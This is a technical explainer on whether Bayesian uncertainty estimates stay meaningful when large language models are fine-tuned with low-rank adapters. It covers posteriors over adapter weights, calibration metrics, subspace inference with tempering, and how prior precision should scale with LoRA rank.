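# Whether Bayesian uncertainty survives parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large pretrained models

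## What is a posterior over weight updates, and what would it mean for its uncertainty to survive?

Fine-tuning means training a large pretrained model further on examples of a particular task. Adjusting all of a modern language model's billions of weights for every new task takes a lot of memory and storage. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning avoids most of this by leaving the pretrained weights unchanged and training a small add-on called an adapter. Ordinary training produces one setting of the adapter's weights, whereas Bayesian fine-tuning produces a probability distribution over settings, called the posterior. The posterior gives more probability to settings that explain the training data well. Predictions then come from many plausible adapters, and the disagreement among them is used to measure uncertainty.

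This distribution covers only the adapter. Bayesian fine-tuning treats the rest of the model as if it were known exactly. How much this matters depends partly on what the uncertainty is used for.

### Why a single fine-tuned model is overconfident

Winogrande is a test of common sense in which a model must choose which of two candidates fills the blank in a sentence. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark for Bayesian adapters, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model from the Qwen3 family on 640 such sentences. Accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but the model's average penalty for giving low probability to the right answer got worse, from 1.66 to 2.61. Always assigning 50% to each candidate would score 0.69, so the fine-tuned model's probabilities were much worse than uniform guessing even though it chose the right answer far more often.

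The gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on the size of the training set. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it averaged about 26 percentage points with 160 training sentences and about 5 with 10,234.

Even after the adapter gets all of its few hundred training examples right, the optimiser can still lower the training loss by raising the probabilities of the correct answers from 0.9 towards 1, so it keeps doing so. No mistakes remain in the training set to penalise the overconfidence. When the model then gets new questions wrong, it does so with confidence close to 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) described the same pattern in neural networks generally, with further training overfitting the probabilities past a certain point.

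Pretraining suffers less from this because its datasets are enormous. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) gave this contrast as their reason for applying Bayesian methods to fine-tuning in particular. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) still start from the same problem of small datasets in *Bayesian-LoRA*.

Many adapters fit 640 sentences about equally well, and ordinary training returns only one of them. If those adapters would disagree on a new sentence, the user sees one answer and no sign of the disagreement.

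### Averaging over plausible weights

Write $\theta$ for the adapter's parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to all the training answers, which is the product of its probabilities for each answer. The prior $p(\theta)$ describes how plausible each adapter is before any data are seen. It is often a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $1/\lambda$ for every parameter, where $\lambda$ is the prior precision. The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to one. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps a point estimate, either the $\theta$ that maximises the likelihood (MLE) or the one that maximises the likelihood times the prior (MAP).

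To answer a new question $x$, the Bayesian method averages over the whole posterior. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{p(y \mid x, \theta_1) + \cdots + p(y \mid x, \theta_S)}{S}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the posterior. We can't compute it exactly for a network of this kind, so in practice we draw $S$ adapters, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_S$, from the posterior, run the model once with each, and average the output probabilities. Averaging the weights instead would just give another single model. Samplawski and colleagues use ten samples. The averaged prediction is less confident where the samples disagree.

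Averaging the predictions of sampled adapters helps because the penalty, $-\log p$, is a convex function, so the averaged prediction never does worse than the samples do on average. Suppose two sampled adapters give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20, while the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69. Averaging can still do worse than a good point estimate if the posterior contains many poor adapters, and it doesn't correct a mistake that every sample makes.

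In 2023 Yang and colleagues fitted a Gaussian around an already trained adapter (the Laplace approximation) for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model. With the 640-sentence Winogrande training set, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 31 points to 2, while accuracy stayed at about 67%. In newer tests with the same training set and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Samplawski and colleagues found that the method narrowed the gap only from 23 points to 19. BLoB, a form of variational inference that learns a Gaussian over part of the adapter during training, reduced it to 11.

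### The weight update and its posterior

The adapter in nearly all this work is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021. They had GPT-3 in mind, with 175 billion parameters, where storing a separately fine-tuned copy for each task is prohibitively expensive. LoRA keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds an update:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA.$$

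If $W_0$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, then $B$ is $n_{\text{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n_{\text{in}}$. The rank $r$ is small, often 8. Together, $B$ and $A$ have $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ entries. For a 4096-by-4096 matrix at $r = 8$, that is $8 \times 8192 = 65{,}536$ trainable parameters, 1/256 of the $4096^2 = 16{,}777{,}216$ in the full matrix. Yang and colleagues trained roughly 6 million parameters in total across the layers they adapted in LLaMA2-7B.

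An adapter posterior is a distribution $p(B, A \mid \mathcal{D})$ with $W_0$ fixed. Each draw of $B$ and $A$ gives a draw of $\Delta W = BA$, so the adapter posterior also defines a distribution over the weight updates that a product of this shape can express.

The saving matters more for Bayesian methods than for ordinary training, because a Gaussian needs a covariance for every pair of parameters. For the matrix above, that is about 4.3 billion entries for the adapter and about 280 trillion for the full matrix. Even the adapter's covariance is too big to store in full for a whole model, so some researchers reduce the number of parameters further. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek et al., 2026) puts the distribution on an $r \times r$ core matrix between two fixed projections, which leaves 64 numbers per weight matrix at $r = 8$.

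### Two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a yes-or-no prediction of 50% has the maximum, 1 bit. A standard result of information theory splits the entropy of the posterior predictive in two:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[H[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I[y; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

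The aleatoric part is the entropy of each sampled model's prediction, averaged over the models. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, or how much, on average, learning the answer would reveal about which adapter is right. In practice, one computes it by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total.

The two samples from earlier, with "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, average to 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each sample has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both samples gave 0.5 instead, the averaged prediction and the total uncertainty would be the same, but all of the uncertainty would be aleatoric.

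A user who sees only the averaged 50% cannot tell these cases apart, though they call for different actions. In the first, another labelled example could help decide between the two adapters. In the second, the adapters already agree, so there is no disagreement for a new label to resolve. Choosing examples to label by total entropy therefore wastes effort on questions that are simply noisy, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

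Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) criticised this split in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They found incoherencies in both measures and questioned whether the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to the total. One weakness is that the epistemic part can be small even when the samples favour opposite answers. If the two samples give 0.6 and 0.4, for example, it is only 0.03 bits, because each sample is close to undecided.

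Gillis and Trappenberg add that the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the chosen model and is not a fact about the data. An adapter posterior assigns no uncertainty to $W_0$, so uncertainty about the pretrained weights cannot appear in the epistemic term. It is either counted as aleatoric or missed entirely.

### How to score a set of probabilities

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts predictions into $K$ bins by confidence (the probability of the top answer), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

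$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\big|.$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of predictions in bin $k$ and $N$ is the number of predictions. Say a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them at confidence 0.9 and 40 at confidence 0.6. It gets 45 of the 60 right (75%) and 24 of the 40 right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and work on Bayesian adapters mostly uses 15.

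Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$ over the test set, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true answer and the logarithm is natural. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily, with a loss of 4.6 when the true answer was given probability 0.01. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, coded as 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 0.02 for putting 90% on the right answer, 1.62 for putting 90% on the wrong one, and 0.5 for an even split. Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities.

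AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how an uncertainty score ranks inputs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. If two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.8, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. The same calculation can measure how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones.

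A useless model can have a low ECE. When Samplawski and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) with BLoB on the 640 Winogrande sentences, its ECE was an excellent 0.016. But its accuracy was 50.1% on questions with two options, and its NLL of 0.694 is almost exactly what always predicting 50% would give. The model was well calibrated because it did little more than guess. Plain fine-tuning of the same model reached 57% accuracy with an ECE of 0.40 and an NLL of 3.98. The BLoB model also has the better NLL, so one has to look at accuracy to see the problem. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with BLoB had a much worse ECE, 0.108, but was right 77% of the time.

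Temperature scaling, proposed by Guo and colleagues, is an alternative to any Bayesian method and takes little compute. It divides a trained model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by a single number $T$, chosen to maximise the likelihood of held-out data. On a yes-or-no question, $T = 2$ turns a confidence of 0.99 into about 0.91. Accuracy doesn't change, because the top answer stays the same. But every 0.99 becomes 0.91, whether the question is familiar or bizarre, and the epistemic part of the uncertainty remains zero because there is still only one model.

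### What "survive" could mean

Someone who asks whether uncertainty survives the restriction to an adapter may have any of three things in mind.

One question is fidelity, or whether the adapter posterior resembles the posterior over all the weights. The two cannot match in weight space, because the adapter posterior gives no probability to weight changes the adapter cannot make. Their predictions might still be close. Checking this requires a trustworthy reference, and none is available for a model with billions of weights. For smaller networks, a compute-intensive sampling method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can provide one. Gillis and Trappenberg report that, in these networks, approximations that take less compute often differ substantially from the reference.

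Another is calibration, meaning that the final probabilities match observed frequencies on data like the training data. ECE and NLL measure this, and most papers on Bayesian adapters test it. It does not require a posterior, since a point estimate with a well-chosen temperature may be well calibrated.

In the most demanding sense, uncertainty survives if it rises on inputs unlike the training data and if acting on it leads to better outcomes than ignoring it. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour under such distribution shift. Active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next, tests usefulness directly. Samplawski and colleagues start from ten labelled examples, train an adapter, request labels for the ten candidates with the highest epistemic uncertainty, and repeat. If the uncertainty estimates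 are informative, this procedure should produce a good model with fewer labels.

Uncertainty can survive in one sense but not in another. Even the exact posterior over every weight depends on its prior and likelihood, so its probabilities can be badly calibrated if those are poor assumptions. An adapter posterior could miss most of the full posterior and still be used to pick the right questions for a human to check.

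## What happens to a posterior when most weights are held fixed?

In a linear model, holding some weights fixed can only reduce the uncertainty about a prediction. The reduction can be very small for inputs that resemble the training data and very large for inputs that don't. A model with two weights shows both effects, and the same algebra applies to any number of weights.

### Two weights, one of them frozen

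Suppose a model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and the observed answers contain Gaussian noise with variance 10. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with precision $\lambda = 0.2$ (variance 5). All 18 training examples have the input (1, 1), so they provide information about the sum $w_1 + w_2$ but none about the difference $w_1 - w_2$.

With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior of a linear model is exactly Gaussian. Its precision matrix $H$, the inverse of its covariance, adds a term from the prior to a term from the 18 examples:

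$$H = 0.2\begin{bmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix} + \frac{18}{10}\begin{bmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2 & 1.8\\ 1.8 & 2\end{bmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} \approx \begin{bmatrix}2.63 & -2.37\\ -2.37 & 2.63\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each weight has a variance of 2.63. Their covariance is negative because a larger $w_1$ requires a smaller $w_2$ to keep their sum near its fitted value. When $w_2$ is frozen at its fitted value, constraining the sum also constrains $w_1$, so the variance of $w_1$ falls to $1/H_{11} = 0.5$.

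Freezing $w_2$ conditions the posterior on one value of $w_2$ instead of averaging over all its possible values, which removes the part of the variance of $w_1$ that comes from not knowing $w_2$. For every unit that $w_2$ rises, the best value of $w_1$ falls by 0.9, so this part is $0.9^2 \times 2.63 = 2.13$. The variance left after freezing is 0.5.

For an input $x$ and a weight covariance $\Sigma$, the variance of the prediction before adding noise is $x^\top \Sigma x$. At the input (1, 1), freezing $w_2$ lowers this variance only from 0.53 to 0.5, because the examples had already determined the sum of the weights. At (1, −1), freezing lowers it from 10 to 0.5. The prior alone gives $w_1 - w_2$ a variance of $5 + 5 = 10$, and the full posterior correctly keeps that value because the data contain no information about this difference. The frozen model's variance is 20 times too small only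 because freezing treats $w_2$ as known. The reduction in variance depends on the input and is greatest where the training data carry the least information.

### The inequality for any subspace

More generally, one can confine the weights to

$$w = w_0 + Pz,$$

where $w_0$ is fixed, each column of the matrix $P$ is an allowed direction, and $z$ holds the coordinates along those directions. Freezing $w_2$ corresponds to a single column, (1, 0). The core matrix used by Dubovik and colleagues fits the same form, because the weight update is linear in the core matrix's entries. At rank 8, $z$ lists those 64 entries, so the covariance over a matrix of 16.8 million weights has rank 64 at most.

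Up to a constant, the log posterior of the full model is $-\tfrac12 (w - \hat w)^\top H (w - \hat w)$, where $\hat w$ is the posterior mean. Substituting $w_0 + Pz$ leaves a quadratic in $z$ with precision matrix $P^\top H P$, provided that the prior on $z$ is the original prior restricted to the subspace. The covariance of the weights is then

$$\Sigma_P = P\,(P^\top H P)^{-1} P^\top.$$

Faller and Martin (2026), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, give a short proof that this is never larger than $H^{-1}$. Let $M = H^{1/2}P$ and $\Pi = M(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top$. Then

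$$H^{-1} - \Sigma_P = H^{-1/2}\,(I - \Pi)\,H^{-1/2}.$$

The matrix $\Pi$ is symmetric and satisfies $\Pi^2 = \Pi$, so it is an orthogonal projection, and so is $I - \Pi$. For any input $x$, the lost predictive variance is therefore a squared length:

$$x^\top (H^{-1} - \Sigma_P)\, x = \big\lVert (I - \Pi)\, H^{-1/2} x \big\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

The loss is zero exactly when $H^{-1}x$ is a combination of the columns of $P$, so one well-chosen direction is enough to keep all the uncertainty about one input. In the example, the direction (1, −1) keeps the full variance of 10 at the input (1, −1) but leaves zero variance at (1, 1). Faller and Martin derive the best subspace of a given size for a whole set of inputs, and it also depends on the inputs in the set. In practice, one has to choose the subspace from training inputs, and it may not suit later ones.

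### Why the subspace model is a different model

A reparameterisation describes the same model in new coordinates. For example, replacing $P$ with $PC$, for any invertible matrix $C$, relabels the coordinates and leaves $\Sigma_P$ unchanged. Going from $w$ to $z$ is not a reparameterisation, because most settings of $w$ have no corresponding $z$. Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues illustrate this in *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) with a round Gaussian in the plane, cut along a line. The line has no area, so no change of variables turns the density over the plane into the density along the line. They therefore treat the subspace model as a different model that shares many functional properties with the original.

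The same holds for language models. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point in applying subspace inference to them, and *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2026) again puts a Gaussian prior on $z$ alone, around fixed pretrained weights. Better sampling therefore cannot recover the lost variance. In the example, 0.5 is already the exact posterior variance for a model in which $w_2$ is known.

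### Many examples and few parameters

With $w_2$ frozen, increasing the number of examples of the input (1, 1) from 18 to 1,800 reduces the variance of $w_1$ from 0.5 to about 0.006. The frozen model's variance at (1, −1) is then also about 0.006, while the full posterior's variance there is still 10.

Izmailov and colleagues described this problem for neural networks. A full network usually has far more weights than training examples, so the data leave many directions undetermined. A subspace of five dimensions has far fewer parameters than examples. Its posterior concentrates tightly around the maximum-likelihood setting, the samples hardly differ, and the averaged prediction is as overconfident as a single model's. Their remedy was a tempered posterior, which weakens the likelihood:

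$$p_T(z \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid z)^{1/T}\, p(z).$$

Setting the temperature $T$ to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and as $T$ grows the result approaches the prior. For image classification, subspace inference needed temperatures of 5,000 or 10,000, chosen by cross-validation. CIFAR-100, one of the datasets used, has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, so at $T = 5{,}000$ all of them together count for as much as ten normally would. With $T$ close to 1, subspace inference did no better than maximum-likelihood training.

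They also compared three kinds of subspace, each built around an already trained network. These are the results for a 164-layer image classifier:

| Subspace | Directions | NLL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random vectors in weight space | 0.686 | 80.2% |
| Trajectory | Main directions of movement when training continues at a high learning rate | 0.665 | 80.5% |
| Low-loss curve | A plane containing a path of nearly constant loss between two separately trained networks | 0.649 | 81.6% |

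The curve subspace did best with only two dimensions, fewer than either of the others. It also required the most compute, roughly three times as much as training one network. The gap between random and trajectory directions is less certain, because an appendix table in the same paper lists 0.686 for the trajectory subspace as well.

Izmailov and colleagues showed the difference more directly on a synthetic regression problem with 400 training points in three separate intervals. They checked whether uncertainty grew outside those intervals. It barely grew with ten random directions but did grow with ten trajectory directions, and it adapted best to the distance from the data with the two-dimensional curve subspace. The random subspace evidently contained few functions that agreed on the training points and disagreed elsewhere.

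Trajectory-subspace sampling also did well on some real regression data. On one aircraft-control dataset, its nominal 95% intervals contained 94% of the test answers, compared with 86% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 image classification, however, temperature scaling a single network gave more than four-fifths of the NLL improvement achieved by variational inference in the trajectory subspace, for all three architectures. These tests are from 2019 and used image classifiers and small regression networks, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models, although the argument about concentration doesn't depend on the architecture.

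### What a wider prior or a temperature can repair

Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, proposed another correction. Their method keeps a posterior over $S$ of a network's $D$ weights and fixes the rest at their fitted values. To make up for the missing variance, they multiply the prior precision by $S/D$, which widens the prior. In the two-weight example this halves $\lambda$ to 0.1. The table gives the predictive variance at three inputs, with a temperature of 18 for comparison:

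| Posterior | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.53 | 10 | 2.63 |
| $w_2$ frozen | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $w_2$ frozen, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| $w_2$ frozen, $T = 18$ | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |

The wider prior restores exactly the right variance at (1, 1) but barely helps at (1, −1). The temperature brings the variance at (1, −1) closer to the correct value but makes (1, 1) far too uncertain. No choice of $\lambda$ or $T$ gets both right, because the frozen model always has the same variance at these two inputs. At (0, 1) the variance is zero for any $\lambda$ or $T$, because the prediction depends only on $w_2$, which is frozen. Changing the prior or temperature can widen the posterior only along the directions that are still trained.

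Choosing better directions therefore helps more than rescaling poor ones, and an experiment by Daxberger and colleagues supports this. They took an image classifier with 11.2 million weights and kept a posterior over 42,438 of them (0.38%), with all their covariances. On the most heavily corrupted test photographs, the NLL was 1.47 when they selected the weights with the largest estimated variances. It was 2.82 when they picked the same number at random, not much better than the point estimate's 3.03. An ensemble of five separately trained networks reached 1.88.

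The method worsened calibration on familiar data, raising ECE on ordinary handwritten digits from close to zero for the point estimate to 0.05 for the selected subnetwork. A weight with large variance also doesn't necessarily affect predictions much. When the researchers first estimated the variances with a diagonal Laplace approximation, they ended up selecting weights attached to inactive units. Those weights kept their full prior variance because the data had no effect on them, but changing them had little effect on any prediction. They switched to variances from SWAG, which ignores weights with zero training gradients. *Laplace Redux* (2021), which describes software for the Laplace approximation, includes the subnetwork method.

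Newer work confirms that concentration is a problem, at least for some choices of direction. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) used the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, which are the ones the data determine best. On a wavy synthetic curve, they added directions until 90% intervals covered at least 90% of held-out points. This took 31 directions for 50 training points and 43 for 1,000 with the ordinary posterior, but only two in both cases when they divided the log-likelihood by the number of training points (equivalent to setting $T = N$). On a dataset of concrete strengths, three directions were enough with this scaling, whereas the ordinary posterior covered only about 60% of the points even with 50 directions.

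Setting $T = N$ left the intervals essentially unchanged when the training set grew from 50 points to 1,000, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data. Their width comes from a scaling rule and a fitted prior, so good coverage on familiar data doesn't mean they measure how much the model has yet to learn.

Faller and Martin dispute that tempering is necessary. They report that when they choose directions by their effect on predictions, they need neither an ad hoc temperature nor thousands of parameters to approximate the full Laplace posterior. For a small clothing classifier with 12,458 weights, using 120 such directions lowered the ECE from 0.041 to 0.010, whereas selecting 120 individual weights lowered it only to 0.040. This fits the two-weight example, where the direction (1, −1) preserved the variance of 10 without a temperature.

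The temperature also compensates for errors unrelated to subspaces. Posteriors over all of a network's weights often predict better with $T$ below 1, which narrows them. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that the strength of this effect depends far more on the approximation method than on the choice among simple prior families. The effect was pronounced for variational inference that treats all weights as independent. They applied the temperature to the prior as well as the likelihood and tried no values above 1, so they didn't test Izmailov and colleagues' remedy. The results do suggest that a well-performing temperature doesn't measure how much uncertainty the subspace lost.

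### Partly random networks can still be expressive

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, questioned whether the full posterior is the right standard. They proved that a network can produce almost any continuous distribution of outputs from very few random parameters. If the output has $n$ dimensions, $n$ random biases are generally enough.

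The random biases act as an extra, noisy input. The remaining weights are fixed, but in a wide enough network they can transform this noise into the desired output distribution at each $x$. The randomness has to enter before the last layer, because if only the last layer is random and its weights are Gaussian, a regression output is always Gaussian.

The theorem supports the case for adapters less than it may seem to, because it assumes that one can choose the deterministic weights to shape the noise, whereas fine-tuning keeps most of them at their pretrained values. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, and a network that can represent the right distribution may still not learn it from 640 examples.

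Their experiments tested whether making every weight random improves predictions. Across four inference methods and eight datasets, they found no systematic benefit. In one test, they trained a large image classifier on CIFAR-100 with variational inference. The negative log-likelihood was 0.862 for a point estimate, 0.944 with all weights random, and 0.834 with only the last block and output layer random. Making only the input layer random gave 0.861, about the same as the point estimate.

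The fully random classifier used a crude approximation whose errors may have outweighed the benefit of covering more weights, so its result doesn't show that the exact posterior over all weights would lose to a partial one. The tests on small regression networks are more informative because they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is much more accurate. On ordinary test data, performance improved as the researchers sampled more weights and then levelled off. When the test data came from a gap in the training inputs, performance first improved and then got worse. This is surprising if the full posterior is the ideal for unfamiliar inputs, and it suggests that the usual priors over weights are poor assumptions.

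Sharma and colleagues state that partly random networks do not approximate the full posterior predictive, but they argue that these networks can still be useful.

### Where the Gaussian result stops

The inequality also holds for a neural network if we replace the network with its linear approximation around the fitted weights. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights then takes the place of $x$, and the proof is unchanged. In a binary classifier, losing variance makes the predictions more confident. A standard approximation divides a logit $m$ with variance $v$ by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$ before converting it to a probability. A logit of 3 gives 79% with a variance of 10, but 94% with a variance of 0.5.

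Without the linear approximation, the guarantee fails because the posterior may not be Gaussian, and conditioning then lowers the variance only on average over the possible frozen values. Suppose $w_2$ is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, and $w_1$ always has mean zero but has variance 1 when $w_2 = 0$ and 100 when $w_2 = 1$. The overall variance of $w_1$ is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10.9$, but freezing $w_2$ at 1 raises it to 100.

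Sampling causes a separate difficulty because a Gaussian fitted near the trained weights can assign probability to settings where the real network behaves quite differently. In Edeling and Coveney's synthetic test with 1,000 training points, running samples from the ordinary posterior through the network pulled the average prediction away from the data and made the intervals too wide. The linear approximation gave an acceptable average prediction, but its nominal 95% intervals covered only about 40% of the held-out points, even with 50 directions. So a restricted posterior can look too wide or too narrow depending on how predictions are computed from it.

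An adapter leaves nearly the entire pretrained model frozen. The best argument for ignoring uncertainty about the frozen weights is that pretraining may have determined them very precisely. If $H_{22}$ in the example were 200 instead of 2, freezing $w_2$ would lower the variance of $w_1$ only from 0.504 to 0.5, and the variance at (1, −1) only from 0.52 to 0.5. Pretraining data could determine the weights that matter to the pretraining task this precisely, but may leave undetermined some combinations of weights that matter only to the new task. The adapter posterior provides no way to tell which combinations pretraining determined precisely.

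## What does writing the update as a product of two small matrices change?

The subspace arguments so far apply when the allowed directions are fixed before the posterior is computed. LoRA instead trains both $B$ and $A$, and since the update is their product, the effect of changing one matrix depends on the other. A Gaussian over the factors is therefore not a Gaussian over the update, and many different pairs of factors give exactly the same model.

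### A curved set of updates

Adding two members of a linear subspace gives another member. Rank-1 matrices don't have this property:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both matrices on the left have rank 1, but their sum has rank 2, so no rank-1 adapter can produce it. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) identifies LoRA with the Burer–Monteiro factorisation, an older optimisation technique that limits a matrix's rank by writing it as a product of two thin matrices. The rank limit is nonconvex, meaning the average of two allowed updates may exceed it.

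A small change to the factors changes the update by

$$\delta(\Delta W) \approx \delta B\, A + B\, \delta A.$$

For a 4096-by-4096 matrix at rank 8, these changes span $8 \times (8192 - 8) = 65{,}472$ directions out of 16.8 million, and the current $B$ and $A$ determine which ones. Near a fitted adapter, these directions act like the columns of $P$ in the previous section, so a Gaussian fitted there can lose variance in the same way. Over larger distances, LoRA is less restrictive than a fixed subspace. A matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank 1 wherever the entry is, so LoRA can change any single weight on its own, whereas a core matrix between fixed projections is limited to the same 64 directions.

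### The prior on the update

Suppose every entry of $B$ and $A$ has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 = 1/\lambda$. Each entry of the update is a sum of $r$ products:

$$\Delta W_{ij} = B_{i1}A_{1j} + \cdots + B_{ir}A_{rj}.$$

Each product has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 \cdot \sigma^2 = \sigma^4$. The $r$ products are independent, so the entry has variance $r\sigma^4$. Different entries are uncorrelated. If they lie in different columns, every term of their covariance contains the mean of a product of two distinct entries of $A$, which is zero. If they lie in different rows, the same argument applies with $B$ in place of $A$.

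The distribution isn't Gaussian, however. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is three times its squared variance, so each product has a fourth moment of $3\sigma^4 \cdot 3\sigma^4 = 9\sigma^8$. Expanding the fourth power of the sum gives $r$ terms of this size, plus six terms of size $\sigma^8$ for each of the $r(r-1)/2$ pairs of products:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta W_{ij}^4] = 9r\sigma^8 + 3r(r-1)\sigma^8 = 3r(r+2)\sigma^8, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta W_{ij}^4]}{(r\sigma^4)^2} = 3 + \frac{6}{r}.$$

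This ratio is the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. It is 3 for a Gaussian, 9 for a rank-1 update and 3.75 for a rank-8 update. Compared with a Gaussian of the same variance, the prior at low rank makes very small and very large entries more likely. The large entries also cluster, because all entries in a row of the update share a row of $B$.

Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, derive these moments and follow them through the network. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the output $f(x)$ with respect to the entries of $\Delta W$, taken at the pretrained weights. To leading order,

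$$\text{Var}[f(x)] \approx r\sigma^4 \lVert g(x) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{Cov}[f(x), f(x')] \approx r\sigma^4 \langle g(x), g(x') \rangle.$$

Independent Gaussian noise of variance $r\sigma^4$ on all 16.8 million weights would give the same values. So, to this order, the prior loses no predictive variance at any input, even though every draw from it has low rank. A method can still lose variance later, for example by approximating the posterior around one fitted pair of factors.

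In a test on a small network, the variance formula was accurate to within 2% at ranks of 8 and above, as long as the prior moved the output by a standard deviation of about 0.05 or less. When the prior moved the output much more, the formula overestimated the variance, by more than 50% once the standard deviation reached about 0.3.

These formulas depend on $r$ and $\sigma$ only through $r\sigma^4$. A rank-4 prior with $\sigma = 1$ and a rank-16 prior with $\sigma \approx 0.71$ therefore give the same variances, and only finer features such as the kurtosis distinguish them.

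### How the prior precision should change with the rank

LoRA software usually multiplies $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. The variance of each entry of the update, written $\theta$, then becomes

$$\theta = \Big(\frac{\alpha}{r}\Big)^2 r\sigma^4 = \frac{\alpha^2}{r\lambda^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\theta\, r}}.$$

To keep the prior on the update constant, $\lambda$ has to fall as $r^{-1/2}$, so $\lambda$ should be halved when the rank goes from 8 to 32. If $\lambda$ were left unchanged, the same increase in rank would cut the variance of the update to a quarter. A user who raised the rank to give the adapter more freedom would therefore also be tightening its prior.

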